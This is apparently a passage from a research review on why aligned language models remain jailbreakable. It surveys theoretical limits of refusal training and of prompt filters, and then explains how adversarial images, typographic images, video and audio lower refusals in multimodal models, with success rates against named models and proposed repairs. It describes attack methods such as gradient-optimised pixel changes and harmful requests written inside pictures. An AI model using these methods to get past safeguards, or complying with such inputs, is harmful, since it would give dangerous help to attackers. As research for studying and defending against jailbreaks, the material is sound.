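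They also used the theory to improve training. For harmful requests, they replaced the usual penalty with a penalty for moving away from the answer the earlier model gave to a safer version of the request. Averaged over 11 ways of asking, including plain requests, the attack success rate fell from 42.0% to 37.0% on one set of requests and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another. A score for general helpfulness fell from 6.8 to 6.6. The usual penalty evidently explains some of the weakness, but most attacks that had worked before still worked.

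### Small changes that keep the meaning

*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, by Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), looks for the weakness in the structure of the network. It considers tiny changes to the numbers that represent each token as it enters the model. Some changes alter how the model interprets the request, and some alter how likely it is to answer. A refusal-escape direction is a change that makes the model more likely to answer without altering the request's harmful meaning.

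In the simplest case, let g be the direction that increases the willingness to answer fastest, and û the direction, scaled to length 1, that changes the harmful meaning. The refusal-escape direction R is what remains of g after the same kind of subtraction that Arditi and colleagues used to remove the refusal direction:

R = g − (û · g) û

R is zero only when the harmful meaning alone determines willingness, as it would for an ideally trained model around a harmful request. In the full theory, û becomes a set of directions that can differ between inputs.

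Chen and colleagues trace R backwards from the end of the network and show that it is exactly the sum of contributions from several kinds of component. One contribution arises at the end, where the direction that decides between answering and refusing doesn't line up completely with the directions that carry the harmful meaning. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. Other contributions arise on the way:

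- in the attention and feed-forward layers, which do most of the processing and which training can shape freely
- in the normalisation steps, which rescale each representation
- in the residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

The contributions from normalisation, the residual connections and the end of the network are present at almost every input in the region unless certain equations hold. The attention and feed-forward layers would have to cancel these contributions to make R zero.

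Cancelling R can conflict with usefulness because the same layers also produce the model's useful answers. Chen and colleagues assume that the functions involved are analytic, a strong kind of smoothness. If two analytic functions agree throughout a small region, they agree throughout any connected region that contains it. Cancelling R exactly around harmful requests would therefore also determine what the layers do around harmless requests in the same connected region. If useful answers need the layers to do something else there, no choice of weights can do both.

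The theorem applies only if the two requirements differ. Chen and colleagues think it very unlikely that they coincide, but don't prove that they differ in any particular model. An even easier way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to cancel R approximately rather than exactly. The S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(−100x)) is analytic, yet it is within 0.0001 of zero for every x below −0.1 and within 0.0001 of one for every x above 0.1. Similarly, a network might almost cancel R near harmful requests and behave quite differently near harmless ones. Chen and colleagues accept that partial suppression may be enough for a practical defence, but leave open how much less useful it would make the model.

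The result also doesn't by itself produce a prompt that anyone could type. Tokens are discrete, so a tiny change to the numbers that represent one usually gives numbers that match no token. The attacker would need real tokens whose combined effect is enough to move the model from refusing to answering, and the theorem doesn't show that they exist.

Chen and colleagues also studied jailbreaks that had already worked, made with five known methods on five open-weight models of 4 to 14 billion weights. They moved the input gradually from the refused request to the successful jailbreak, and often got a harmful answer in the first half of the path, at points that don't correspond to text. Nearly all of the local shift towards answering lay along the escape direction. Their choice of û makes this result less impressive. They defined û as whatever the refusal responded to in the original request,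 so R is zero at that request by construction. Any influence from tokens that the jailbreak added therefore counted as an escape, even if those tokens changed the meaning. They also didn't compare successful jailbreaks with failed ones.

### Filters weaker than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on separate filters that screen prompts, which a developer might use if training can't guarantee safety. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

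The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve, even with many processors working in parallel. Cryptographers have credible candidates but have not proved that any of them is secure. The proof also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's weights or internal activity, and that it lets innocent prompts through, since a filter could otherwise be perfectly safe by blocking everything.

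Ball and colleagues defend the premise that the filter is much faster than the model. Developers want filters to be cheap to run. If a filter were as capable as the model, developers could use it in the model's place, but they would then have to make sure the filter was safe.

The theorem shows that filtering fails for at least one model, which is specially constructed for the proof. This rules out a general filtering method that would be safe for every model, including one that its developers don't understand or trust, but a filter for one honestly trained model could still work. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Ball's co-author Greg Gluch, points out that the theorem doesn't show that an arbitrary deployed model can be jailbroken. Yet Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) concluded that there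 would always be a way through, whatever protections developers built.

Ball and colleagues admit that their model may be contrived, but warn against dismissing the result for that reason. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain by using a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical. Ciphers that the model can read but the filter can't are a more ordinary example of the same gap in ability.

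The theorem doesn't rule out monitors that read a model's internal activity, or filters as powerful as the model, although Marinov and Fitzgerald caution that a powerful filter might also be open to attack. A separate theorem covers filters that screen answers, and it holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. But it assumes that harm in the answer is hard to recognise, as in Ball and colleagues' example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. Plain instructions for making a weapon are much easier to spot, so this theorem has little bearing on the most familiar kind of jailbreak.

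Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, combine this argument with the idea that training only makes harmful answers less likely. They put filters of limited power around a range of models and found that the rate of harmful answers fell as the filters did more work, then levelled off above zero. However, they identified harm by keywords, so some of the remaining "harmful" answers may have been harmless ones that contained those words. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that no filter could reduce the rate to zero.

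### Existence and cost

There are other impossibility arguments. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), for example, starts from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth. Even if one of these arguments did show that every useful model has a jailbreak, finding it could still be infeasible. Similarly, people rely on ciphers with 128-bit keys to protect their bank accounts, although trying every key would break them, because there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys to try.

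An existence theorem for jailbreaks doesn't measure how much effort it takes to find one. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should measure this effort, known in computer security as the work factor. If one model can be jailbroken on the first attempt and another only on the tenth, a test that allows ten attempts reports a success rate of 100% for both. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead counted the computation an attack used before it succeeded on half of the requests. In one family of open models, a gradient-based search needed 20 times as much computation against the model with 7 billion weights as against the one with 0.5 billion, while attacks from ready-made templates needed only 2.8 times as much.

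Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that defenders should aim to make attacks too resource-intensive for realistic attackers rather than seek perfect robustness. The US instead demands a model that cannot be jailbroken, but no finite amount of testing could show that a model meets that standard.

Of the four main arguments, only Wolf and colleagues' comes close to describing an easy attack, because it limits the prompt's length. But a short prompt can still be hard to find. There are far too many possible 14-sentence prompts to search through, and the theorem's prompt is drawn from a bad source that the attacker can't reach. The experiment used a retrained copy of the model instead. This is realistic for an open-weight model, but anyone who can retrain the model can remove its refusals directly and doesn't need a jailbreak. For a closed model, the attacker would have to use text from another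 model, which might not work.

### A model that lacks the knowledge

All four arguments exclude a model that refuses everything, which is safe but useless. They apply less strongly to a useful model that has never learned the dangerous material. In Wolf and colleagues' terms, such a model has no source of correct harmful answers to bring out. Su and colleagues' theorem assumes that the model learned harmful answers in pretraining. A refusal-escape direction might still get the model to comply, but its wrong or empty answer would not help the attacker.

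In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of this kind, with 6.9 billion weights, on pretraining text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed about 8% to 9% of the total. The models did poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons, and showed no loss in unrelated abilities. They still did poorly after as many as 10,000 steps of further training on text about biological threats. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, have typically failed within a few hundred steps.

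Removing documents from the training data gives limited protection. When O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information in the prompt, the models could use it, so a model with a search tool could look up what its developers had left out. None of the defences they tested, alone or together, withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the missing information. A much more capable model might also work out some of the missing steps from ordinary biology, which a test on small models can't rule out. Removing documents also helps only where the harm depends on specific knowledge. A model needs no special knowledge to write insults or lies, so the arguments about rare behaviours and leftover answers still apply to those.

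## Why images and sound are easier to manipulate than text

Chen and colleagues' refusal-escape directions are hard to exploit with text, which is made of discrete tokens. Images and sound are continuous, so an attacker can change them by very small amounts. Anyone with a model's weights can calculate which changes make a harmful answer more likely. An attacker can use this method against a closed model only if an image made with another model also works on it, and the evidence on that is mixed.

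### How images and sound enter a model

A language model first looks up each token of the prompt in a table that holds one list of numbers per token. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes how open multimodal models add images to the prompt. A vision encoder, a separate network already trained to process images, turns the pixels into numbers. A connector, which can be as simple as multiplication by a matrix, then maps these numbers into the same space as the token representations. The language model processes the results in the same way as the text tokens. In MiniGPT-4, an open model built on Vicuna, an image takes the place of 32 tokens.

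*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for other inputs, with a separate encoder for each kind. An audio encoder converts a waveform, a long series of sound pressure measurements, into representations that the model combines with those of the text. A video is a sequence of images, often with a soundtrack, so a model can process it with its image and audio encoders. Some models work differently. Meta's Chameleon, for example, converts an image into tokens from a fixed list and processes them together with the text from the start.

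The lookup table limits what an attacker can do with text, because every token's starting numbers must match one of its entries. A connector has no such table, so it can produce numbers that lie between those of two words or far from those of any word. An image can therefore put the language model into states that no typed prompt would reach.

### Why small changes add up

A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, because each pixel has one value each for red, green and blue. In the standard textbook example, a model adds up these values, each multiplied by a weight, to get a score. The attacker wants to raise the score without changing any value by more than a small amount ε. The best way is to raise every value that has a positive weight by ε and lower every value that has a negative weight by ε. The score then rises by

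Δs = ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Suppose the values run from 0 to 1, ε is 8/255 and the average size of a weight is 0.001. A change of 8/255 is hard to see, and its effect through any one value is only about 0.00003. Over the whole image, however, the score rises by

150,528 × 8/255 × 0.001 ≈ 4.7

If the score is the logarithm of the odds that the model complies, this multiplies the odds by about 110, which raises a 1% chance of complying to just over 50%.

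Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.001, raising and lowering the values at random typically moves the score by about 0.012, nearly 400 times less than the attacker's changes do. Ordinary camera noise is therefore no threat, and the attacker needs the gradient to know whether to raise or lower each value.

A real model behaves almost like a simple sum when the input changes very little, so an attacker with the weights can change the image slightly, calculate the gradient again and repeat. With text, the gradient also gives a direction, but there may be no token in that direction. Replacing a token is a large change, and the gradient is a poor guide to its effect, so the attacker has to try many replacements and keep the few that help.

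An image also gives the attacker far more possible inputs than text does. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) calculate that there are about 10^362,507 possible color images of 224 × 224 pixels. Such an image fills 32 positions in MiniGPT-4's prompt. Filling those positions with words from a 10,000-word vocabulary allows only 10^128 combinations.

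### The 2023 experiments

Carlini and colleagues tried to make chat models produce a particular toxic word or short phrase in an otherwise innocent conversation. They first attacked through text, using the two leading search methods to change up to 30 tokens. The better method succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-2, an old model with no safety training, but no more than 8% of the time on Vicuna, which its developers had trained to avoid such language. When the researchers altered images instead, they succeeded every time on all the multimodal models they tested (LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4). LLaVA needed the smallest changes, about a third as large as those for MiniGPT-4, so details of a model's design affect how easy it is to attack.

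The test was easy to pass because any reply containing the chosen word counted as a success. In one case, Vicuna swore at the user and then said it was joking. The researchers also used an image to get advice on escaping punishment for murder, but they thought the advice was poor, which they blamed on the model's limited ability.

Carlini and colleagues suspected that the text attacks had failed because the search methods were weak, not because Vicuna was secure. To check, they built test problems on GPT-2 that they had already solved by trying huge numbers of prompts. The better of the two search methods solved only 11.1% of these problems, and only 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens. They predicted that a stronger search method would also break text-only models, and the following month Zou and colleagues broke Vicuna with their suffixes. So part of the gap between 100% for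 images and 8% for text came from how undeveloped text attacks still were.

Qi and colleagues tested how widely a single image could work. They made an image that raised the probability of 66 hateful sentences, then showed it to MiniGPT-4 with each of 40 harmful instructions. They sampled ten replies to each instruction and judged them by hand. For comparison, they searched for a text with the same aim and as many tokens as the image. The table shows how often the model gave a harmful answer when the attacker could change the image or text without limit.

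| Kind of instruction | Ordinary image | Attack image | Attack text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on social groups | 26.2% | 78.5% | 58.5% |
| Disinformation | 48.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Violence and crime | 50.1% | 84.0% | 24.0% |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |

The hateful sentences contained no disinformation and no instructions for crimes, yet the image made the model produce both much more often. The image evidently weakened refusal in general instead of just making the model repeat those sentences. A picture of a panda with much smaller changes also raised all four rates, to between 50.0% and 80.0%. The text attack needed about 12 times as much computation as the image attack and did worse in every category, and for violence and crime it made harmful answers rarer.

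MiniGPT-4 gave harmful answers to about half of the instructions in two categories even without an attack, so a version of LLaVA built on Llama 2, which had more thorough safety training, is a better test. Given prompts that tend to lead models to write toxic text, it did so 9.2% of the time without an attack image and 52.3% with one.

The attack images were also somewhat fragile. When Qi and colleagues added noise to one of them and had an image generator reconstruct a clean picture, MiniGPT-4's rate of toxic text fell from 67.2% to between 29.9% and 39.3%, depending on the amount of noise, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary image. The researchers warned that this cleaning step might fail against an attacker who knew about it, and Nasr and colleagues' later results for other defences support that concern.

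Neither group of researchers claimed that images must always be easier to manipulate than text. Qi and colleagues noted that there was no theoretical guarantee of this, and that better ways of searching through text might narrow the gap.

### Sound

The same arithmetic applies to sound. Ten seconds of speech, measured 16,000 times a second, contains 160,000 values, slightly more than the image in the textbook example. An attacker who has the model's weights can change each value slightly in the direction that most helps the attack.

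There is much less evidence for sound than for images. Of the 65 studies whose experiments Jain and colleagues compare in their survey, 58 involve images or video and only nine involve audio. They point out that small changes to a waveform could already fool audio classifiers in 2018, and argue that multimodal models inherit this weakness when developers build them around existing audio encoders. That is a good reason to expect optimised sound to work as a jailbreak, but making a model mishear a recording is different from making it give a harmful answer. Hughes and colleagues did get harmful answers with altered recordings, but they made the changes at random, so their results don't show how much an attacker would gain from having the model's weights.

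### Images that work on only one model

Attack images add little to the risk from open-weight models, because an attacker can simply remove those models' refusals. They would be a more serious problem if images made with an open model also worked on closed ones. Researchers expected this kind of transfer because it was already well known between image classifiers, and Zou and colleagues' suffixes had transferred to some commercial chat models.

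Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested image jailbreaks on more than 40 open models. They made images for 30 of the models, one model at a time, and every image jailbroke the model it was made for. Finding an image took about as long whether or not the underlying language model had received safety training. But none of the images worked on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or the same language model. Images made for eight models at once jailbroke all eight but failed on every model outside the group.

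Partial transfer appeared only between models that were almost identical. In one test, the researchers made an image for one model and tried it on three others that had started from the same weights but had trained on additional data. The image raised a score for harmful and helpful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60% on those three, compared with about 87.5% on the original. In another test, they made an image for a model early in its training and tried it on later versions. After three passes through the training data instead of one, the score was about 40%, not far above the score of about 30% without an attack. Images made for a group of eight models closely related to a target did transfer strongly to it, with one exception.

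The exception was a model whose developers had trained its connector alone before training it together with the language model. No image transferred to this model, although it had started from the same weights as the others. Schaeffer and colleagues took this as a sign that transfer depends on how the connector passes the image to the language model.

They also suggested that image attacks often fail on other models because the attacker has too many possible images to choose from. Their images had 512 × 512 pixels, which allows about 10^1,900,000 different images, against at most about 10^100 for a typical text suffix. A search can therefore easily find an image that exploits peculiarities of the models it is attacking, even eight of them at once, rather than a weakness that other models share. If so, the large number of possible images makes an attack easy on models whose weights the attacker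 has, but also makes it likely to fail on other models.

### Why attack images often fail to transfer

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers a more precise explanation by distinguishing attacks that change the input, which all models share, from attacks that change a model's internal representation, which each model arranges in its own way.

Suppose two models represent every input with two numbers. The first complies when its first number is high, so its compliance score has the weights w = (1, 0). The second stores the same two numbers in the opposite order, so its weights are (0, 1). The models respond identically to every input, so a jailbreak that changes the input works equally well on both. But an attacker who adds (1, 0) directly to the representation raises the first model's score by 1 and leaves the second's unchanged.

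Real representations have thousands of numbers, which makes an accidental match much less likely. If the second model's representation is a random rotation of the first's and has H dimensions, the average size of the effect on the second model, as a share of the effect on the first, is about

√(2 / (πH))

For H = 4,096, this is about 1.2%, and the change is as likely to lower the second model's score as to raise it.

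Gupta and colleagues tested the idea on language models by placing continuous vectors, which correspond to no real tokens, in front of a prompt. Vectors that jailbroke one model mostly failed on other developers' models. They did transfer between 13 versions of one small Llama model that differed only in some further training. These versions' representations had cosine similarities above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. The researchers also made text suffixes for pairs of models from a set of 16 multimodal models. These suffixes succeeded up to 100% of the time on some of the other models and failed completely on others.

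Gupta and colleagues argue that an image attack counts as an attack on the representation, even though pixels are as much a shared input as words, because each model's connector translates images in its own way. When they compared different connectors' outputs for the same pictures, no two models were alike. The attack did transfer when they bypassed the connector and altered its output directly, but an ordinary user can't do this because a service accepts only the image itself. The researchers studied only models with a separate encoder and connector, so their explanation may not cover models such as Chameleon. They also cite work suggesting that the representations of different models become more alike as models grow. If that is right, attack images may transfer more easily between larger models.

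### Images against closed models

Some attack images affect today's closed models. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered pictures slightly so that a model would describe a different scene. They made the pictures with open image encoders, without using the target models. The attack succeeded 77.2% of the time on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1. Extra reasoning didn't lower the success rate on GPT-5.5, which was 64% without reasoning and 70% with a high level of it.

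The researchers also asked models to judge whether pictures contained violence, sexual content, illegal activity or shocking material. After the attack, the share of unsafe pictures recognised fell from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. This is a serious concern for companies that use such models to screen uploaded pictures. But mistaking a violent scene for a decorated kitchen is an error of perception, which is different from agreeing to help with something harmful.

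The results of Nie and colleagues are compatible with the earlier failures. Every connector has to pass on what a picture shows, or the model couldn't describe it, so a change to the picture's apparent subject has a good chance of affecting any model. A change that overcomes refusal may instead depend on peculiarities of one connector that other models don't share.

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) nevertheless reports that a more constrained search produces jailbreak images that transfer much better. It attributes the earlier failures to images fitted too closely to the model used to make them, much as Schaeffer and colleagues had suspected. The result does not contradict their work, since they claimed only that their own serious attempts failed.

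Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report the strongest results on recent closed models in *Jailbreak Connectivity*, from tests they ran in September and October 2026. They argue that successful attack images form connected regions rather than isolated points. They took two images that each jailbroke an open Qwen model and gradually blended one into the other. Only 12 of the 21 images along the direct route worked, and most of the failures were near the middle. They then found a curved route between the same two images on which all 21 worked. A defence that recognises particular attack images would therefore miss many others close to them.

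The researchers used Qwen to make images that succeeded on 42% of harmful requests to GPT-5.6 and 47% of those to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Typographic images, which show the request as written words and need no optimisation, succeeded on 17% and 20%. Attack images can evidently have a substantial effect on a model even when the attacker doesn't have its weights.

This wasn't transfer in Schaeffer and colleagues' sense, because Zhang and colleagues guided the search with small classifiers trained on each target model's responses to earlier attack images. In a test on another open model, removing the classifier that predicted refusals cut the success rate from 70.0% to 39.3%. An attacker would first have to collect such responses from the closed model, which gives the company that runs it a chance to notice.

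The figures for the closed models are also hard to interpret. The comparison doesn't include plain requests, so the models may have answered some requests without a jailbreak. On the three open models, plain requests succeeded 5% to 6% of the time. The 13 categories of request also include financial advice and legal opinions, which are much less dangerous than malware. For GPT-5.6, the success rate was 60% for financial advice, 44% for malware and 21% for illegal activity. In *For Research Purpose Only*, four established attacks all failed on GPT-5.6 Sol. This model may therefore be more vulnerable to images than to text, but the two studies used different requests and judges.

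Zhang and colleagues also made a single image meant to work with any harmful request. It succeeded on 34 of 40 new requests to the Qwen model they used to make it and on 22 of 40 to another open model, but they didn't report trying it on GPT-5.6 or Gemini. Their results for the closed models come from images made for particular requests, so those results don't show a universal jailbreak.

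## Why models refuse less when the same request comes as an image or sound

Making optimised images requires computing power and usually access to some model's weights. Anyone who can attach a file can exploit a simpler weakness in multimodal models. A model may refuse a harmful request in text but answer it when part of the request arrives as a picture, video or recording. To measure this effect, researchers need to compare both forms of the request on the same model, because training a model to handle images can also weaken its refusals of plain text.

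### How a picture can lower refusal

The FigStep attack writes the harmful request in an image and leaves only a harmless-looking instruction in the text prompt. The model can read the words in the image, but they don't reach it as text tokens, and it learned to refuse harmful requests mostly in that form. The attack therefore resembles those that use ciphers or rare languages, which also exploit mismatched generalisation.

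In other attacks, the harm appears only when the model combines the text with the picture. Asking how to make the object in a photograph is harmless if the photograph shows a cake, but not if it shows a bomb. A safeguard that checks only the text would miss the difference. MM-SafetyBench, a public set of test requests, is useful for studying such cases because it presents each request both as plain text and as text with an image that supplies part of the meaning.

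An image may also make a model refuse less without adding anything to the request. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice et al., 2025) describes open models that refuse a harmful text but answer it when a blank or irrelevant picture comes with it. This seems to be rarer in more recent models. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (Chen, Dawoud et al., 2026) tested GPT-4o on 313 harmful requests and counted a reply as a success if it scored at least 0.5 on StrongREJECT. The requests succeeded 1.3% of the time as plain text, never with an unrelated harmless picture, and 28.4% of the time with an attack image. Three of the four other models in the study showed the same pattern.

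### The same requests with and without an image

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison in *MMALIGNER*. They sent both versions of 972 harmful requests, from eight MM-SafetyBench categories, to four open models with 7 billion to 11 billion weights and to two commercial models. The table shows how often each model refused.

| Model | Text only | Text and image | Fall in percentage points |
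|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 41.56% | 0.62% | 40.94 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.35% | 4.01% | 26.34 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.00% | 49.79% | 32.21 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 76.23% | 49.28% | 26.95 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.02% | 57.00% | 26.02 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 69.03% | 46.91% | 22.12 |

The four open models fell by an average of 31.61 points. The two commercial models fell somewhat less, but they still answered or sidestepped about half of the requests that came with an image.

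Models might refuse less only because the harmful intent was harder to see in the version with an image. In the first of two checks for this, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash whether the two versions of each request had the same intent. The models answered yes for 97% and 98% of the harmful pairs. This check is weaker than it looks, because the judges saw only the text part of the version with an image and could not have known whether the picture supplied what the text left out.

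The second check examined replies that weren't refusals. GPT-5.4-mini was used to classify whether each reply addressed the original plain-text request. On average, 61.43% of the replies addressed it fully, 31.00% did so partly, and 7.07% were off topic. This is better evidence, since a model must have understood the original request to address it. The results varied widely between models. Only 25.00% of LLaVA-NeXT's replies addressed the request fully, compared with 79.76% of Llama's.

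The size of the fall is also less certain than the table suggests. When the researchers tested a repair, they measured the unrepaired models again on 772 of the same image requests. LLaVA now refused 196 of them (25.39%), although it had refused only six of all 972 in the first test. LLaVA-NeXT refused 29.15%, about as often as it had refused plain text. Qwen2.5-VL refused fewer than before and Llama refused more. The researchers must have run the models or counted refusals differently in the two tests. If the text rates are unchanged, the new figures reduce the average fall to about 19 points. Llama Guard Vision, a safety classifier, also rated 61% to 90% of the unrepaired models' replies harmless. All six models refused less when an image was present, but many of the replies they gave instead of refusing were not dangerous.

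### A refusal mechanism that images fail to trigger

An image might damage the mechanism that produces refusals, or it might leave the mechanism intact but fail to set it off. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues computed a direction d̂ in each open model that points from harmless text requests to harmful ones that the model refuses, much as Arditi and colleagues had done. They then gave each request x the score

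s(x) = (e(x) − μ) · d̂

Here e(x) is the representation of the input's last token at one layer, and μ is the average representation of harmless requests of the same type (with or without an image). The score measures how far a request lies from that average in the direction of refusal.

Next, they looked for the score at which the model begins to refuse. They took 20 harmless requests, pushed each one's representation along d̂ until the model refused, and used the median distance as the boundary τ. If τ is 10, for example, the model would refuse a text request that scores 12 but answer its image version if that scored only 7.

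In Qwen2.5-VL, 91.56% of the harmful text requests lay beyond the boundary, compared with only 42.59% of the harmful requests with images. In Llama, the share fell from 88.99% to 51.85%. In the two LLaVA models, it fell from about 32% to nearly zero.

The researchers also showed that the mechanism still works when an image is present. They took 50 harmless image requests for each model and moved their representations by the distance τ. Moving them along d̂ made the models refuse 68% to 92% of the requests. Moving them the same distance in the opposite direction produced refusals at most 8% of the time, and in a perpendicular direction at most 18%. A move of that size therefore rarely causes refusal unless it is along d̂.

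Refusal directions learned from text also work on video. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) tested unsafe videos paired with harmless-sounding questions. Adjusting the models with these directions raised refusals from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL and from 26.2% to 78.2% in Qwen3.5, without any training on videos. InternVL 3.5 improved much less, from 4.7% to about 12%.

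These experiments are good evidence that the last stage of the refusal mechanism still works with images. They are weaker evidence about why harmful images don't activate it. Zhao and colleagues found that representations just before the answer, at the last token of the input, mostly reflect the decision to refuse. Finding that a request falls short of the refusal boundary at that point is therefore close to finding that the model is about to answer it. The failure must happen earlier, between reading the image and deciding what to do.

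### Moving image requests across the boundary

Zhang, Li and colleagues used the boundary to repair the models. If δ = s(x) − τ is a harmful image request's distance beyond the boundary, their training minimises a weighted sum of two penalties:

log(1 + e^(−δ)) and max(0, δ)²

The first penalty is large when a request's representation falls short of the boundary, falling from about 3.05 at δ = −3 to 0.31 at δ = 1. The second is zero until the representation crosses the boundary and then grows, because pushing a representation too far can make the model's output incoherent. Other penalties keep the representations of harmless image requests unchanged.

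Training on 200 pairs raised the average refusal rate on the other 772 harmful image requests from about 38% to 99.81%. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same amount of data raised it to 67.26%. The repaired models' scores on two tests of general ability fell by about 1.1% and 1.6%, and no model refused more than 3.33% of a set of harmless image requests.

The result was near-perfect partly because the training and test requests were similar. On SaLAD, a separate collection of everyday safety problems, refusals rose from 23.75% to 75.00%. After further training on 1,000 ordinary image instructions, the repaired models refused 83.00% of the harmful requests in MM-SafetyBench, about twice as many as models repaired by standard methods. An attack that altered images using knowledge of the repair succeeded at most 5% of the time, but the search for effective alterations was short, so this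 is weak evidence that the repair would withstand a determined attacker. The repair can't help with harm that exists only in pictures, such as sexual images, if the model never learned to refuse anything similar in text.

### Distant representations or missing examples

Yang, Stice and colleagues attribute the drop in refusals to the distance between image and text representations. The model learned to refuse from text examples, and the connector may turn an image into representations far from those of any text in that training. In one version of LLaVA, image tokens were more than 30 times as far from text tokens as text tokens were from each other.

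Across a handful of open models, those with a larger gap gave more unsafe answers to 750 harmful requests with related pictures. The correlation was 0.71, which could easily arise by chance with so few models. The stronger evidence comes from an experiment called ReGap, which changed the gap itself. Developers usually train the connector by having the model predict captions for pictures. ReGap adds a penalty for distance:

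L = L_caption + α × (1/mn) Σ Σ ‖vₐ − t_b‖²

L_caption is the usual loss, and the sums run over all m image tokens vₐ and n text tokens t_b. The constant α keeps the penalty from outweighing the main task.

This extra penalty reduced unsafe answers from LLaVA by up to 16.3% without lowering its general performance. It used no harmful requests or refusals, so a lack of safety examples can't be the whole problem. But the improvement was partial, and the models, including MiniGPT-4, were small and old.

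A different explanation is that safety training seldom covers images. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, after testing six models on moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. They presented each dilemma as a short text and as a picture that also contained the written dilemma. In a third version, the model described the picture, copied out the words in it, and then answered from its own description.

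Gemini 2.5 Flash often declined to answer when given the dilemma in either text form, but almost never when it saw the picture directly. The descriptions contained much the same information as the pictures, and every model could copy the writing almost perfectly, so a failure to read the dilemma doesn't explain the difference. Llama 3.2 90B also responded less to the number of lives at stake when it saw the picture. In text, it chose to act with a probability of about 0.1 when acting would save one person and sacrifice ten, and about 0.6 when it would save ten and sacrifice one. With the picture, the probability stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 whatever the numbers.

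This is useful evidence that the form of the input matters, though getting a model to answer a moral dilemma isn't a jailbreak. Yang and colleagues offer the lack of safety data as a hypothesis but didn't test it. One could test it by training a model on refusals of harmful images and checking whether the weakness disappears. The repair experiments come close to this. Supervised fine-tuning on 200 image requests raised average refusals substantially, but it helped LLaVA-NeXT far more than LLaVA. In another comparison, training only the connector on the same requests reached about 71%. That result fits both explanations, since the training supplied examples of refusal and also changed how images enter the language model.

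The explanations are compatible. The distance between image and text representations can explain why refusals learned from text don't carry over to images, and the lack of image examples can explain why later training didn't correct this. Developers could address either cause. ReGap's results suggest that bringing image representations closer to text ones helps even without new safety data, but training on harmful image requests has produced larger gains so far.

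### Video

In *V-DEAL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested six open models with 5,020 videos from three public collections. They asked either a plainly harmful question or a harmless-sounding one on the same topic, with and without the harmful video. The table gives averages across the six models.

| Input | Harmful replies | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful question alone | 14.2% | 77.0% |
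| Harmless-sounding question alone | 12.4% | 41.5% |
| Harmful question with video | 35.8% | 53.0% |
| Harmless-sounding question with video | 48.3% | 14.2% |

Adding a video to a harmful question raised the rate of harmful replies in five of the six models. In the sixth, MiniCPM-o 4.5, the rate fell from 24.7% to 20.2%. Using harmless-sounding questions had a larger effect on average than adding a video, as one would expect if the models rely mainly on the text to decide whether to refuse.

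The absolute rates of harmful replies are probably too high. GPT-4o-mini judged each reply without seeing the question, so it might have marked an accurate description of a violent video as harmful help. It also marked 12.4% of replies to the harmless-sounding questions as harmful when there was no video. This matters less when comparing replies to harmful questions with and without video, because the questions were the same.

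The models could identify much of what the videos showed. They labelled basic features with 81% to 96% accuracy, and the most accurate models weren't consistently safer. Inside the models, a harmful video usually produced a weaker refusal signal than a harmful text question did. When Zhang and colleagues instructed the models to summarise the visual evidence before deciding whether to answer, the rate of harmful replies to the harmless-sounding questions fell from 48.3% to 0.8%. The instruction also needs testing on harmless videos, because a model that refused every video would do just as well on this measure. The result still fits the idea that the models detect harm in a video but don't refuse until they have described it in words.

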